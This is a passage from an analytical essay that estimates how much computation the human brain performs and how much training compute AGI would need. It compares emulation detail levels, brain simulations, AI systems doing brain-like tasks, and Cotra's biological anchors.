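At 6,000 eV per multiplication, 20 watts would allow about 2e16 multiplications per second, thousands of times fewer than 1e20. This limit depends heavily on precision, because each bit removed cuts the number of particles needed to a quarter. With 5-bit multiplications, which are closer to the measured precision of synapses, the limit rises to about 1e18 per second. Reaching 1e20 would require precision below 2 bits, and a multiplication that imprecise would do much less than a FLOP.

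Cannell's energy argument is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he assumes much of what proponents of higher estimates dispute. He counts each synaptic event as one multiplication, or a handful of operations at most, and then finds that the brain has roughly the energy such a system would need. This shows that his model is consistent with the brain's energy use. Someone who believes that proteins inside the synapse do most of the computing would reject the model, but would have to explain how the proteins compute so much with so little energy.

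## What it costs to simulate the brain's biology

A modeller who doesn't know whether the proteins inside a synapse compute anything can include them in a simulation just in case, but the simulation then needs far more computing power. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that a model that tracks spikes and connections needs 1e18 FLOP/s, while one that also tracks proteins needs 1e26 FLOP/s.

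*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* studies how to copy a particular person's brain by scanning it in fine detail and running a software model built from the scan. The modellers would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought. The copy should then behave as the original would. The computation required depends mainly on how small the parts are.

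### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Levels 1 and 2 treat the brain as a set of functional modules or connected regions, and level 11 includes quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom give no FLOP/s figure for these three. For the other eight, they multiply the number of quantities the model tracks by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second.

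| Level | What the model adds | Quantities | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 1e15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| 6 | Neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
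| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The inputs for level 4 actually multiply to 1e19, although Sandberg and Bostrom give 1e18.

At level 4, a neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. Level 5 divides it into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each. Together, these two changes account for the whole increase from 1e22 FLOP/s at level 5 to 1e25 FLOP/s at level 6.

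In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought a successful copy would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6, which is why people often quote the figures for those levels, 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The participants were aiming for more than matching the brain's performance. Some wanted at least level 5 to capture what makes an individual's brain distinct, but an AGI doesn't need anyone's memories or personality.

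The estimates AI Impacts collected range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s. Differences in level of detail alone could produce a spread that wide.

### When the cost is an upper bound

The computation a brain simulation uses is an upper bound on the brain's useful computation only if the simulation works. If it doesn't, whatever it leaves out might take more computation than everything already in the model. Nobody has built a working simulation of a human brain at any level of detail, so each figure in the table is an upper bound only if its level includes everything the brain's useful computation depends on.

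Sandberg and Bostrom's plan relies on what they call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on its small-scale details. For example, a computer's programs give the same results despite small variations in the currents in its wires, so an emulator can track the bits and ignore the electronics. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. If the brain's tasks depend on nothing finer than spikes, a level 6 simulation uses at least ten million times as much computation as it needs to.

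Small details may matter, since stimulating a single neuron can affect what an animal decides about a sensation. But the brain works despite a lot of internal noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors were smaller than this noise, the model's behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

Simulating a neuron's biology can take far more compute than reproducing its spikes. The level 5 estimate is 1e11 FLOP/s per neuron, but the smallest Branch-ELM reproduces the spikes of one detailed compartment model with about 1e7. Level 4 also includes updates to idle synapses. If each synapse receives one spike per second, skipping those updates reduces the 1e19 FLOP/s to 1e16 without leaving out any biology.

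### Recent simulations

Researchers from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several other institutions have simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). GeekWire reported that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

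Even this model leaves out much of what a neuron's dendrites may do. According to the project page for Neulite, the simulator the team used, its neurons are "perisomatic", meaning that they have voltage-sensitive ion channels in and around the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive cables. They therefore omit dendritic spikes, which are the basis for much of the biological case for high estimates. The model also has only about 2,900 synapses per neuron, whereas the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 8,000 to 30,000 for neurons in mammals.

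The same report describes two simulations that are close to human size but use point neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku | Up to 32 |
| Digital Twin Brain (human) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
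| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | K computer | 578 |

The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues, has a realistic number of neurons but less than a third as many synapses as the human neocortex alone. No map of the human brain's individual connections exists, so the team used brain scans to estimate how strongly each 3-millimetre cube of tissue connects to the others.

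### Scaling the mouse cortex up to a human brain

Fugaku can perform about 4.4e17 FLOP/s. Simulating the mouse cortex in real time would take a machine 32 times as fast, or 1.4e19 FLOP/s, which works out to 1.6e12 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 1.4e23 FLOP/s. That is 20 times the ceiling set by the brain's energy supply and more than 100 million times Carlsmith's best guess.

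This calculation makes several assumptions:

- An average human neuron costs as much to simulate as one in a mouse's cortex. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum and appear to have few synapses, which would lower the total, but a human neuron with larger dendrites might need more compartments.
- The cost of communication between processors grows in proportion to the number of neurons.
- The features missing from the mouse model, such as learning, would add nothing.
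- Fugaku spends all of its rated speed on the simulation's arithmetic.

The assumption about Fugaku's speed is probably the least accurate. The machine has 7.6 million processor cores, so each core simulated only about one neuron and may have spent much of its time waiting for data. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are now memory and the connections between processors rather than raw processing power.

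Counting only the arithmetic gives a much lower total. Suppose each neuron has 300 compartments, and each compartment is updated 10,000 times per second at 1,000 FLOP per update, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. One neuron then takes 3e9 FLOP/s and a human brain about 3e20. If these numbers are right, Fugaku was doing the simulation's arithmetic at about 0.2% of its rated speed.

A total of 3e20 FLOP/s is within Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range only because of the choice of 300 compartments. With 30 compartments it would be 3e19, and with 3,000, 3e21. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron, using models with one to five compartments. Applying those figures to human neurons gives a different total.

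| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One to five compartments | 3e5 to 4e6 | 3e16 to 3e17 |
| 300 compartments, counting only arithmetic | 3e9 | 3e20 |
| 10,000 compartments (level 5) | 1e11 | 9e21 |
| Hundreds of compartments, at Fugaku's rated speed | 1.6e12 | 1.4e23 |

### What the simulations can do

The mouse simulation does not perform any task. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the cortex as in a resting state. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once) and detailed sensory input, and that it can't rewire its connections. He expects a simulation of a whole monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he stressed that a model can run at that scale and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

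The human-scale simulations have done a little more. Lu and colleagues tuned the Digital Twin Brain to match brain scans from a visual task, and its activity then correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. These scans average the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they can't show whether individual simulated neurons behave correctly. After further training, the model's predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with their actual ratings at 0.66. The cerebellum model reproduced the activity behind a reflex that moves the eyes. None of these results comes close to showing that a simulation could do a person's job.

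Some of the best evidence about behaviour comes from a fruit fly model with very simple neurons. Shiu and colleagues used a nearly complete map of the fly's brain to connect about 127,000 point neurons through 50 million synapses. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, until signals from sugar-sensing neurons had a realistic effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then predicted which neurons would respond during feeding and grooming, and what would happen if experimenters silenced or activated them. Its predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons.

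The fly model leaves out spontaneous activity, direct electrical connections between cells and most effects of neuromodulators. It also has no body, so it predicts activity in the grooming circuits without producing any movement. Other researchers have built simulated flies that walk and fly, but they control them with simpler systems, such as trained artificial networks, rather than a model of the whole fly brain. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that combine a nervous system with a simulated body now reproduce some behaviours.

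Another fly model suggests which details matter most. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 simple neurons, wired like the fly's visual system, and trained it to detect motion. The network developed many of the properties that biologists had found in real fly neurons, but this depended heavily on having the right connections and knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. These details take years to map but add almost nothing to the FLOP/s, because simulating a synapse takes the same amount of computation whichever neurons it connects.

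These results show that simple model neurons with accurate wiring can explain a surprising amount of what a fly does. They are weaker evidence about the human brain, since the tests covered only a few well-studied circuits and involved no long-term learning.

### Two starting assumptions

When nobody has tested whether a biological detail matters, some neuroscientists keep it in the model by default and others leave it out.

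Keeping the detail makes sense for anyone trying to build a faithful copy. Unnecessary detail wastes computing power, but a missing feature could make the project fail with no clue why, so Sandberg and Bostrom think the first working copies might need more detail than later ones. Researchers could simplify a very detailed model step by step, using the original as a "gold standard" to see when the behaviour goes wrong. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends a similar "detail-first" strategy for worms, young zebrafish and flies, whose brains are small enough to measure thoroughly.

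A detailed model has many settings that nobody has measured. The Blue Brain Project built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Without a complete wiring map, the project placed connections where the branches of simulated neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the measured density of synapses. Different combinations of settings in such a model can produce similar activity, so matching an experiment doesn't prove that the model works the way the brain does. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the cause could be a wrong setting or a missing feature.

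A simple model is easier to test. The fly model had only one adjustable number, so it had little room to fit the data by accident. Its wrong predictions are also useful, because if adding electrical connections corrected them, that would be good evidence that those connections matter. But a simple model could pass every available test and still lack something that a harder task requires.

A forecaster might start with a model that includes all the biological detail, at 1e22 or 1e25 FLOP/s, or with a simple one, near 1e15 FLOP/s. Evidence could then lower the first estimate or raise the second.

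An engineer building a copy of a brain has reason to err toward too much detail, because the copy can still work. That reason doesn't apply to forecasting, where including too much detail makes the estimate wrong, just as including too little does.

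## Comparing the brain with AI systems that do the same tasks

A forecaster can also estimate the brain's computation from computers that already do some of its tasks, which avoids having to decide how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The forecaster takes a task that a computer does about as well as a person, measures the FLOP/s the computer uses, and divides by the fraction of the brain that does the same task. If a program needs 1e11 FLOP/s for a task that occupies 1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e13 FLOP/s. If the program performs worse than a person, the forecaster first multiplies its FLOP/s by a guess at how many times more it would need to perform as well.

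This method comes closer than the others to measuring useful computation, because the program can do the task without copying any cells. But it works well only for the few tasks that a machine does at human level and that occupy a known part of the brain.

### The retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good candidate for comparison because it is separate from the rest of the brain and neuroscientists understand it fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina's million output fibres, one from each ganglion cell. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1e6 × 10 × 100 = 1e9 instructions per second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times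 as large as the retina, which gave 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed. He used that figure to predict that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a V100 offered ten times that speed at that price, but nobody had software that let it do a person's work.

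Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the signals of individual ganglion cells, and these need far more computation. Carlsmith used two of them:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability.
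- Batty and colleagues trained a two-layer recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier input, on primate cells. It accounted for about 80% of the variation that a model could have explained.

By his conversions, the convolutional network needs about 1e7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the recurrent one about 1e8, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions. The whole retina would then need 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s. The table scales all three figures up to the brain.

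| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the convolutional network's 1e13 | From the recurrent network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

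The results range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Three of those eight orders of magnitude come from the choice of scaling factor. Moravec preferred volume to neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built differently, and preferred to count neurons. Even the retina's volume is uncertain, with the measurements Carlsmith cites ranging from 1/100,000 to 1/4,000 of the brain's volume.

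The other five orders of magnitude come from the estimates for the retina itself. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movement, while the newer networks have to predict when each cell will fire. He also left out some of the retina's functions, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling that an expected flash didn't come, and adjusting to an enormous range of light levels. But Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if these extra functions took 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and movement.

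The networks probably use more computation than the retina's job requires. The convolutional network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 points. A program in the next comparison can recognise objects in colour images, with 60 times as many input values, using half as much computation. That program presumably also does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges.

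The figure per cell also depends on how many cells share one network. Nearly all the convolutional network's arithmetic is in its early layers, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only slightly more computation than predicting one. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, which gives 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. With 10 cells, about the number in a typical experiment, the figure would be 2e9 FLOP/s per cell, and the highest estimate for the whole brain based on this network would rise from 1e19 to 2e21 FLOP/s. For the recurrent network, he assumed that cells share no computation, which may make its figure too high.

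It isn't clear whether the rest of the brain does more or less computation than the retina for its size. The retina probably learns less than the cortex and has fewer feedback connections, so a piece of cortex might be harder to match. But Moravec argued that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Carlsmith treats the high retina figures as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is too low. Those figures may overstate the computation required, since a smaller network might do the same task. The first network that imitated a pyramidal cell turned out to be about 2,000 times larger than necessary.

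### The visual cortex

EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little computation, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its top five guesses for about 95% of images, and one person scored 94.9% on a similar test. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

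Some evidence suggests that image classifiers and the visual cortex work in similar ways. Both contain units that respond to lines at particular angles and, at later stages, to curves and colours. Researchers have also used an artificial network to design images that make neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire more than any natural image does.

Classifying images is only a small part of what the visual cortex does. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in V1, the first area of a monkey's cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In about half of them, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing, and 28% on average. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of that, so it predicted about 7% of the activity in V1 (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5). The rest may reflect other work, since activity in a mouse's V1 also depends on how the mouse is moving and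 where it thinks it is in a maze.

Carlsmith therefore had to guess what share of the visual cortex is equivalent to a classifier, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person in every respect. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and classifiers do badly on photographs unlike those they trained on. When one research team tested classifiers on objects in unusual positions and settings, their accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. A later model that uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 recovered much of the loss.

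| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation for human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

He says he pulled part of the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". He doubts that the share of the cortex has a definite value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Starting from a different task could also raise the estimate by a couple of orders of magnitude, because a program that finds and outlines every object in a picture needs about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

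Even so, the estimate is hard to raise to 1e20 FLOP/s. If classifying images takes 0.01% of the brain, a total of 1e20 FLOP/s would mean that people use 1e16 FLOP/s to classify images, a million times as much as EfficientNet-B2. People are better at recognising objects, but when Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks clean photographs for a fifth of a second, the networks were more accurate by over five percentage points. People were more accurate than the networks when the team distorted the images.

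### Speech and translation

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about how AI might develop, applied the method to language in 2019. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, used around 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech about as accurately as people do. Drexler assumed this task occupies more than 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain below 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, and he assumed translating takes 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

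Drexler, as quoted by AI Impacts, concluded from several such comparisons that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". Kurzweil made the same kind of comparison using a program that locates sounds and got 1e14.

These figures are probably too low as estimates for the whole brain. A person who listens to a sentence also works out what it means, judges the speaker's mood and decides what to say next, and Deep Speech 2 did none of that. Drexler's share of 0.1% is meant to cover only transcription, but nobody can separate the neurons used for transcription from those used for understanding. Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

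But the shares would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the total to reach 1e20 FLOP/s. If the brain did that much useful computation, each neuron would account for 1e9 FLOP/s, as much as a program that transcribes speech.

### Christiano's objection to the 2023 range

Paul Christiano made this kind of argument against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s in the forum discussion of their forecast. At Sanders's figure of 1e6 FLOP/s per synapse, an image classifier running at 1e10 FLOP/s does as much computation as 10,000 synapses, or roughly one neuron. Christiano pointed out that matching the visual cortex should then take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. But machines already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks, and he didn't know of any such task where they were plausibly a million times short.

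He thought robots were further evidence, because networks with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could control a robot about as competently as an insect controls its body. He read the essay as claiming that one real neuron is worth ten million artificial ones. If that were true, such a network would have less computing power than a single real neuron and should do worse than a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. He also cited Boston Dynamics' walking robots. Their control programs, which engineers mostly wrote by hand, seemed to him to make the robots move better than small animals, using close to one FLOP for each synapse in such an animal.

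Christiano asked whether the 2023 estimate was a sensible guide to how much computation a machine would need for any measurable task. If not, he thought the brain might do much less useful computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated. Or their estimate might be right, in which case programmers had already found methods thousands of times more efficient than the brain's for many tasks, and could probably find more. Either way, AGI should need much less than 1e20 FLOP/s.

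### Sanders's answer

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not expect every program to need as much computation as the part of the brain that does the same job. He wrote that AI was already far better than people at some tasks and that the number of such tasks would grow. Their forecast covered early, inefficient AGIs, but still allowed for requirements up to four orders of magnitude below the brain figure.

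Christiano had also said that by their numbers GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Sanders said they didn't believe this, and Christiano accepted that the comparison was unfair. But he still wanted to know why the size of the human brain should predict the computation needed to automate a whole job when it failed to predict the computation needed for vision.

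Sanders found self-driving cars harder to reconcile with his estimate. A commenter pointed out that they ran on about 1e14 FLOP/s, although driving uses perception, prediction, planning and control, perhaps a tenth of what the brain does. Sanders called this an "excellent argument" and applied the essay's method to driving. If driving takes 1% of the brain, it should need 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s, and the essay's usual margin of four orders of magnitude widens that to between 1e14 and 1e23. The cars' 1e14 was at the bottom of this range, which he found surprising but not shocking, though he admitted that his reasoning was "motivated".

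He also doubted that the cars matched human drivers. In 2023 they needed far more practice than a teenager, and they had trouble with crowded car parks, heavy snow, unmapped streets and firefighters waving them past a burning car. He suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%. He noted that by some accounts about half of the brain is involved in vision, yet progress in machine vision had not brought AI halfway to AGI. He concluded that machines lacked the ability to generalise from a few examples.

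His point about generalising is a good reason not to treat a program's FLOP/s as the full requirement for a human skill. The wide margin is a less convincing defence of the brain estimate. With Drexler's figure of 0.1% of the brain for speech recognition, the same method predicts that Deep Speech 2 would need between 1e13 and 1e22 FLOP/s, but it used 1e9. For image classification, at 0.01% of the brain, the method predicts at least 1e12 FLOP/s, a hundred times what EfficientNet-B2 uses. One low result could be luck, but the speech, vision and driving programs all used amounts at or below the bottom of the predicted range, which suggests that the centre of the range is too high.

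However, the tasks machines already do are a biased sample, because engineers can only automate what their hardware can handle. No carmaker in 2023 could have put 1e18 FLOP/s in a car. If half of human skills needed 1e12 FLOP/s and the other half needed 1e20, only the first half would appear in these comparisons so far. Still, seeing, hearing and moving are among the oldest and most important things brains do, so they are a fairer test than arithmetic or chess.

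### A language model from 2026

Language models do a much wider range of work than the programs Drexler used. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model from Mistral AI, is useful for this comparison because its size is public. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. At two FLOP per parameter, each token takes about 1e11 FLOP, so running the model at 50 tokens a second takes about 5e12 FLOP/s. This estimate excludes the computation for comparing each token with the text before it, which increases as the text gets longer.

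A rate of 5e12 FLOP/s is 1/200 of 1e15 FLOP/s and one twenty-millionth of 1e20. A model could keep up with human speech, at about two or three words a second, on even less: under 5e11 FLOP/s.

The table shows how many real neurons would do as much computation as each system if every neuron did an equal share of the brain's total.

| System | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Equivalent neurons if the brain does 1e15 | Equivalent neurons if the brain does 1e20 to 1e21 |
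|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 | 100,000 | Up to 1 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ten images a second | 1e10 | 1 million | 1 to 10 |
| Mistral Large 4, 50 tokens a second | 5e12 | 500 million | 500 to 5,000 |
| Self-driving car, 2023 | 1e14 | 10 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Current language models can translate, summarise long documents, write working computer programs and answer questions in most academic subjects. In 2023, Sanders wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already smarter than him in some ways and was speeding up his programming. It is hard to believe that 5,000 neurons could do this work. Five hundred million neurons, about 0.5% of the brain, is more plausible, though it might still be too few.

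The 2023 range also seems too high when applied to insects. It implies 1e5 to 1e6 FLOP/s per synapse, so a fruit fly's 50 million synapses would do 5e12 to 5e13 FLOP/s, one to ten times as much as Mistral Large 4. A fly can do things that a language model can't, such as land on a ceiling, but it would be strange if they took more useful computation than writing software.

The functional method turns this into a rough estimate for the brain. If the work that the model does well would occupy 0.1% to 10% of a person's brain, the whole brain would come to 5e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s, a range that includes Carlsmith's best guess. If matching people at that work in every respect took 1,000 times as much computation, the range would be 5e16 to 5e18 FLOP/s. With a share of 1%, reaching 1e20 FLOP/s would require 200,000 times as much. These shares are guesses, and a language model's abilities match those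 of a particular part of the brain even less closely than an image classifier's do.

### What the comparison leaves out

A language model has no body, and controlling hands in real time may require a good deal of computation that writing text doesn't. Much of the brain helps with movement. But the lack of capable robots isn't good evidence of how much computation movement requires, because their hardware may be what limits them. Sanders observed that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly any employers pay them to do it. If robots aren't useful even when a human brain controls them, larger programs won't make them useful.

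Learning is a bigger omission. The figure of 5e12 FLOP/s is for running a finished model whose parameters no longer change, while a brain learns as it works. Updating the parameters continuously by gradient descent would increase the running compute only severalfold, but the model still wouldn't learn from as few examples as a person does. Sanders imagined training a person and an AI to drive one route repeatedly. The AI might eventually drive it better, but the person would do far better on a new route.

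A developer can partly make up for slow learning by giving a model more practice before it is deployed. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. Sanders suggested that a billion miles of driving might similarly produce a good driver that runs on only 1e12 FLOP/s. A low compute requirement for running a model is therefore less impressive if the model needed an enormous amount of training, and it is of little use for jobs that don't allow that much practice, such as teaching swimming, where millions of mistakes with children would be unacceptable.

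Reliability matters more in long jobs than in short tests. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. People also make mistakes, but they often catch them before they cause harm. A person and a model can therefore get the same score on a test of single answers when only the person could do the whole job. More computation may help, as it did for image classifiers on unfamiliar photographs, but nobody knows how much a model would need to be as dependable as a good employee.

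Finally, a whole system can use much more compute than one running copy of a model. A developer can run many attempts at a problem at once and keep the best answer, or have several copies check each other's work. One copy of Mistral Large 4 uses 5e12 FLOP/s, so a job it can do only with a thousand simultaneous attempts would take 5e15 FLOP/s, five times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Reaching 1e20 FLOP/s this way would take 20 million copies working on one person's job at the same time.

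## From brain FLOP/s to training compute

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s gives forecasters a first guess at how much computing power an AGI would need to run. But developers have to train an AGI before anyone can run it, and Moravec's forecasts left training out. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, so it can't be calculated from a FLOP/s figure alone.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. She meant a model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained one, so she derived six possible totals from biology, with medians from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. Five of the six start from the brain's FLOP/s, which she put at 1e15 by counting signals through synapses. The sixth starts from the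 evolution of animals with nervous systems.

### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, to grow from a newborn into a fully productive adult. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP in that time. That is only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

Cotra thought a machine would probably need more than this and, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the total by 1,000. One reason was that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 read as much text as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as what a face looks like, which a model would have to learn. She also thought training a model was more like making something than operating it. In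 a comparison by Paul Christiano, human technologies used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

The result was a median of 1e27 FLOP. She then raised it to 1e28 by ruling out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because someone would probably have built a transformative model if so little were enough. This was also her main reason for doubting the lifetime anchor altogether. She thought it could be right only if developers had either much better learning methods within a few years or a model far smaller than the brain, running on perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s.

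### The neural network anchors

Her three main anchors start from the size of the model. She expected it to run on 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's.

That factor of ten applies to the machine, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from both 1e15 and 1e16 when they derived their range for the brain. The top of their range, 1e21, therefore comes from Cotra's figure for an AI. They then allowed separately for AGI needing up to 10,000 times as much computation as a brain, so at the top of the range they counted some of the machine's inefficiency twice.

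The formula for training compute has three parts:

Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

A "second of experience" is the amount of data a person would take in during one second, which for reading is three or four words. A computer may take more or less than a second to process it.

The number of data points needed depends on how many parameters the model has. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough to match human speed. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP/s has about 3e14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain. Experiments with smaller networks had shown how the data requirement grows with the number of parameters. Her results imply roughly 1e14 data points, or one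 for every three parameters.

The remaining part, the seconds of experience per data point, is the "effective horizon". It is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but a model learning how to pick up a new profession might get useful feedback only after years. Feedback was similarly slow in human evolution, where selection on brains depended on whether people survived and had children.

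Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to 32 years. She split this range into three, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year. Using the middle median of 8.8 hours, or about 3e4 seconds, gives 1e16 × 3e4 × 1e14 = 3e34 FLOP. Changing the horizon from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the total by a million, more than the 100,000-fold gap between 1e15 and 1e20 FLOP/s.

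Most skills mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of her examples, 80% of the data has a horizon of one second, 80% of the rest has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average is then 15 minutes, but it rises to 4.4 years if the share at each step is 20%. She noted that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about 20 minutes, because its fast reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

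### The genome and evolution anchors

For the genome anchor, Cotra supposed that a model could run on 1e16 FLOP/s with only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome (about 750 megabytes). She combined this with a horizon of about five years, because feedback in evolution takes a generation. The median estimate of training compute is 3e33 FLOP.

Each parameter would have to control about 13 million FLOP per second, compared with about 30 in an ordinary network, and nobody knows how to design such a model. She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome anchor were right, a model that learned unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person should have cost about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build one and failed.

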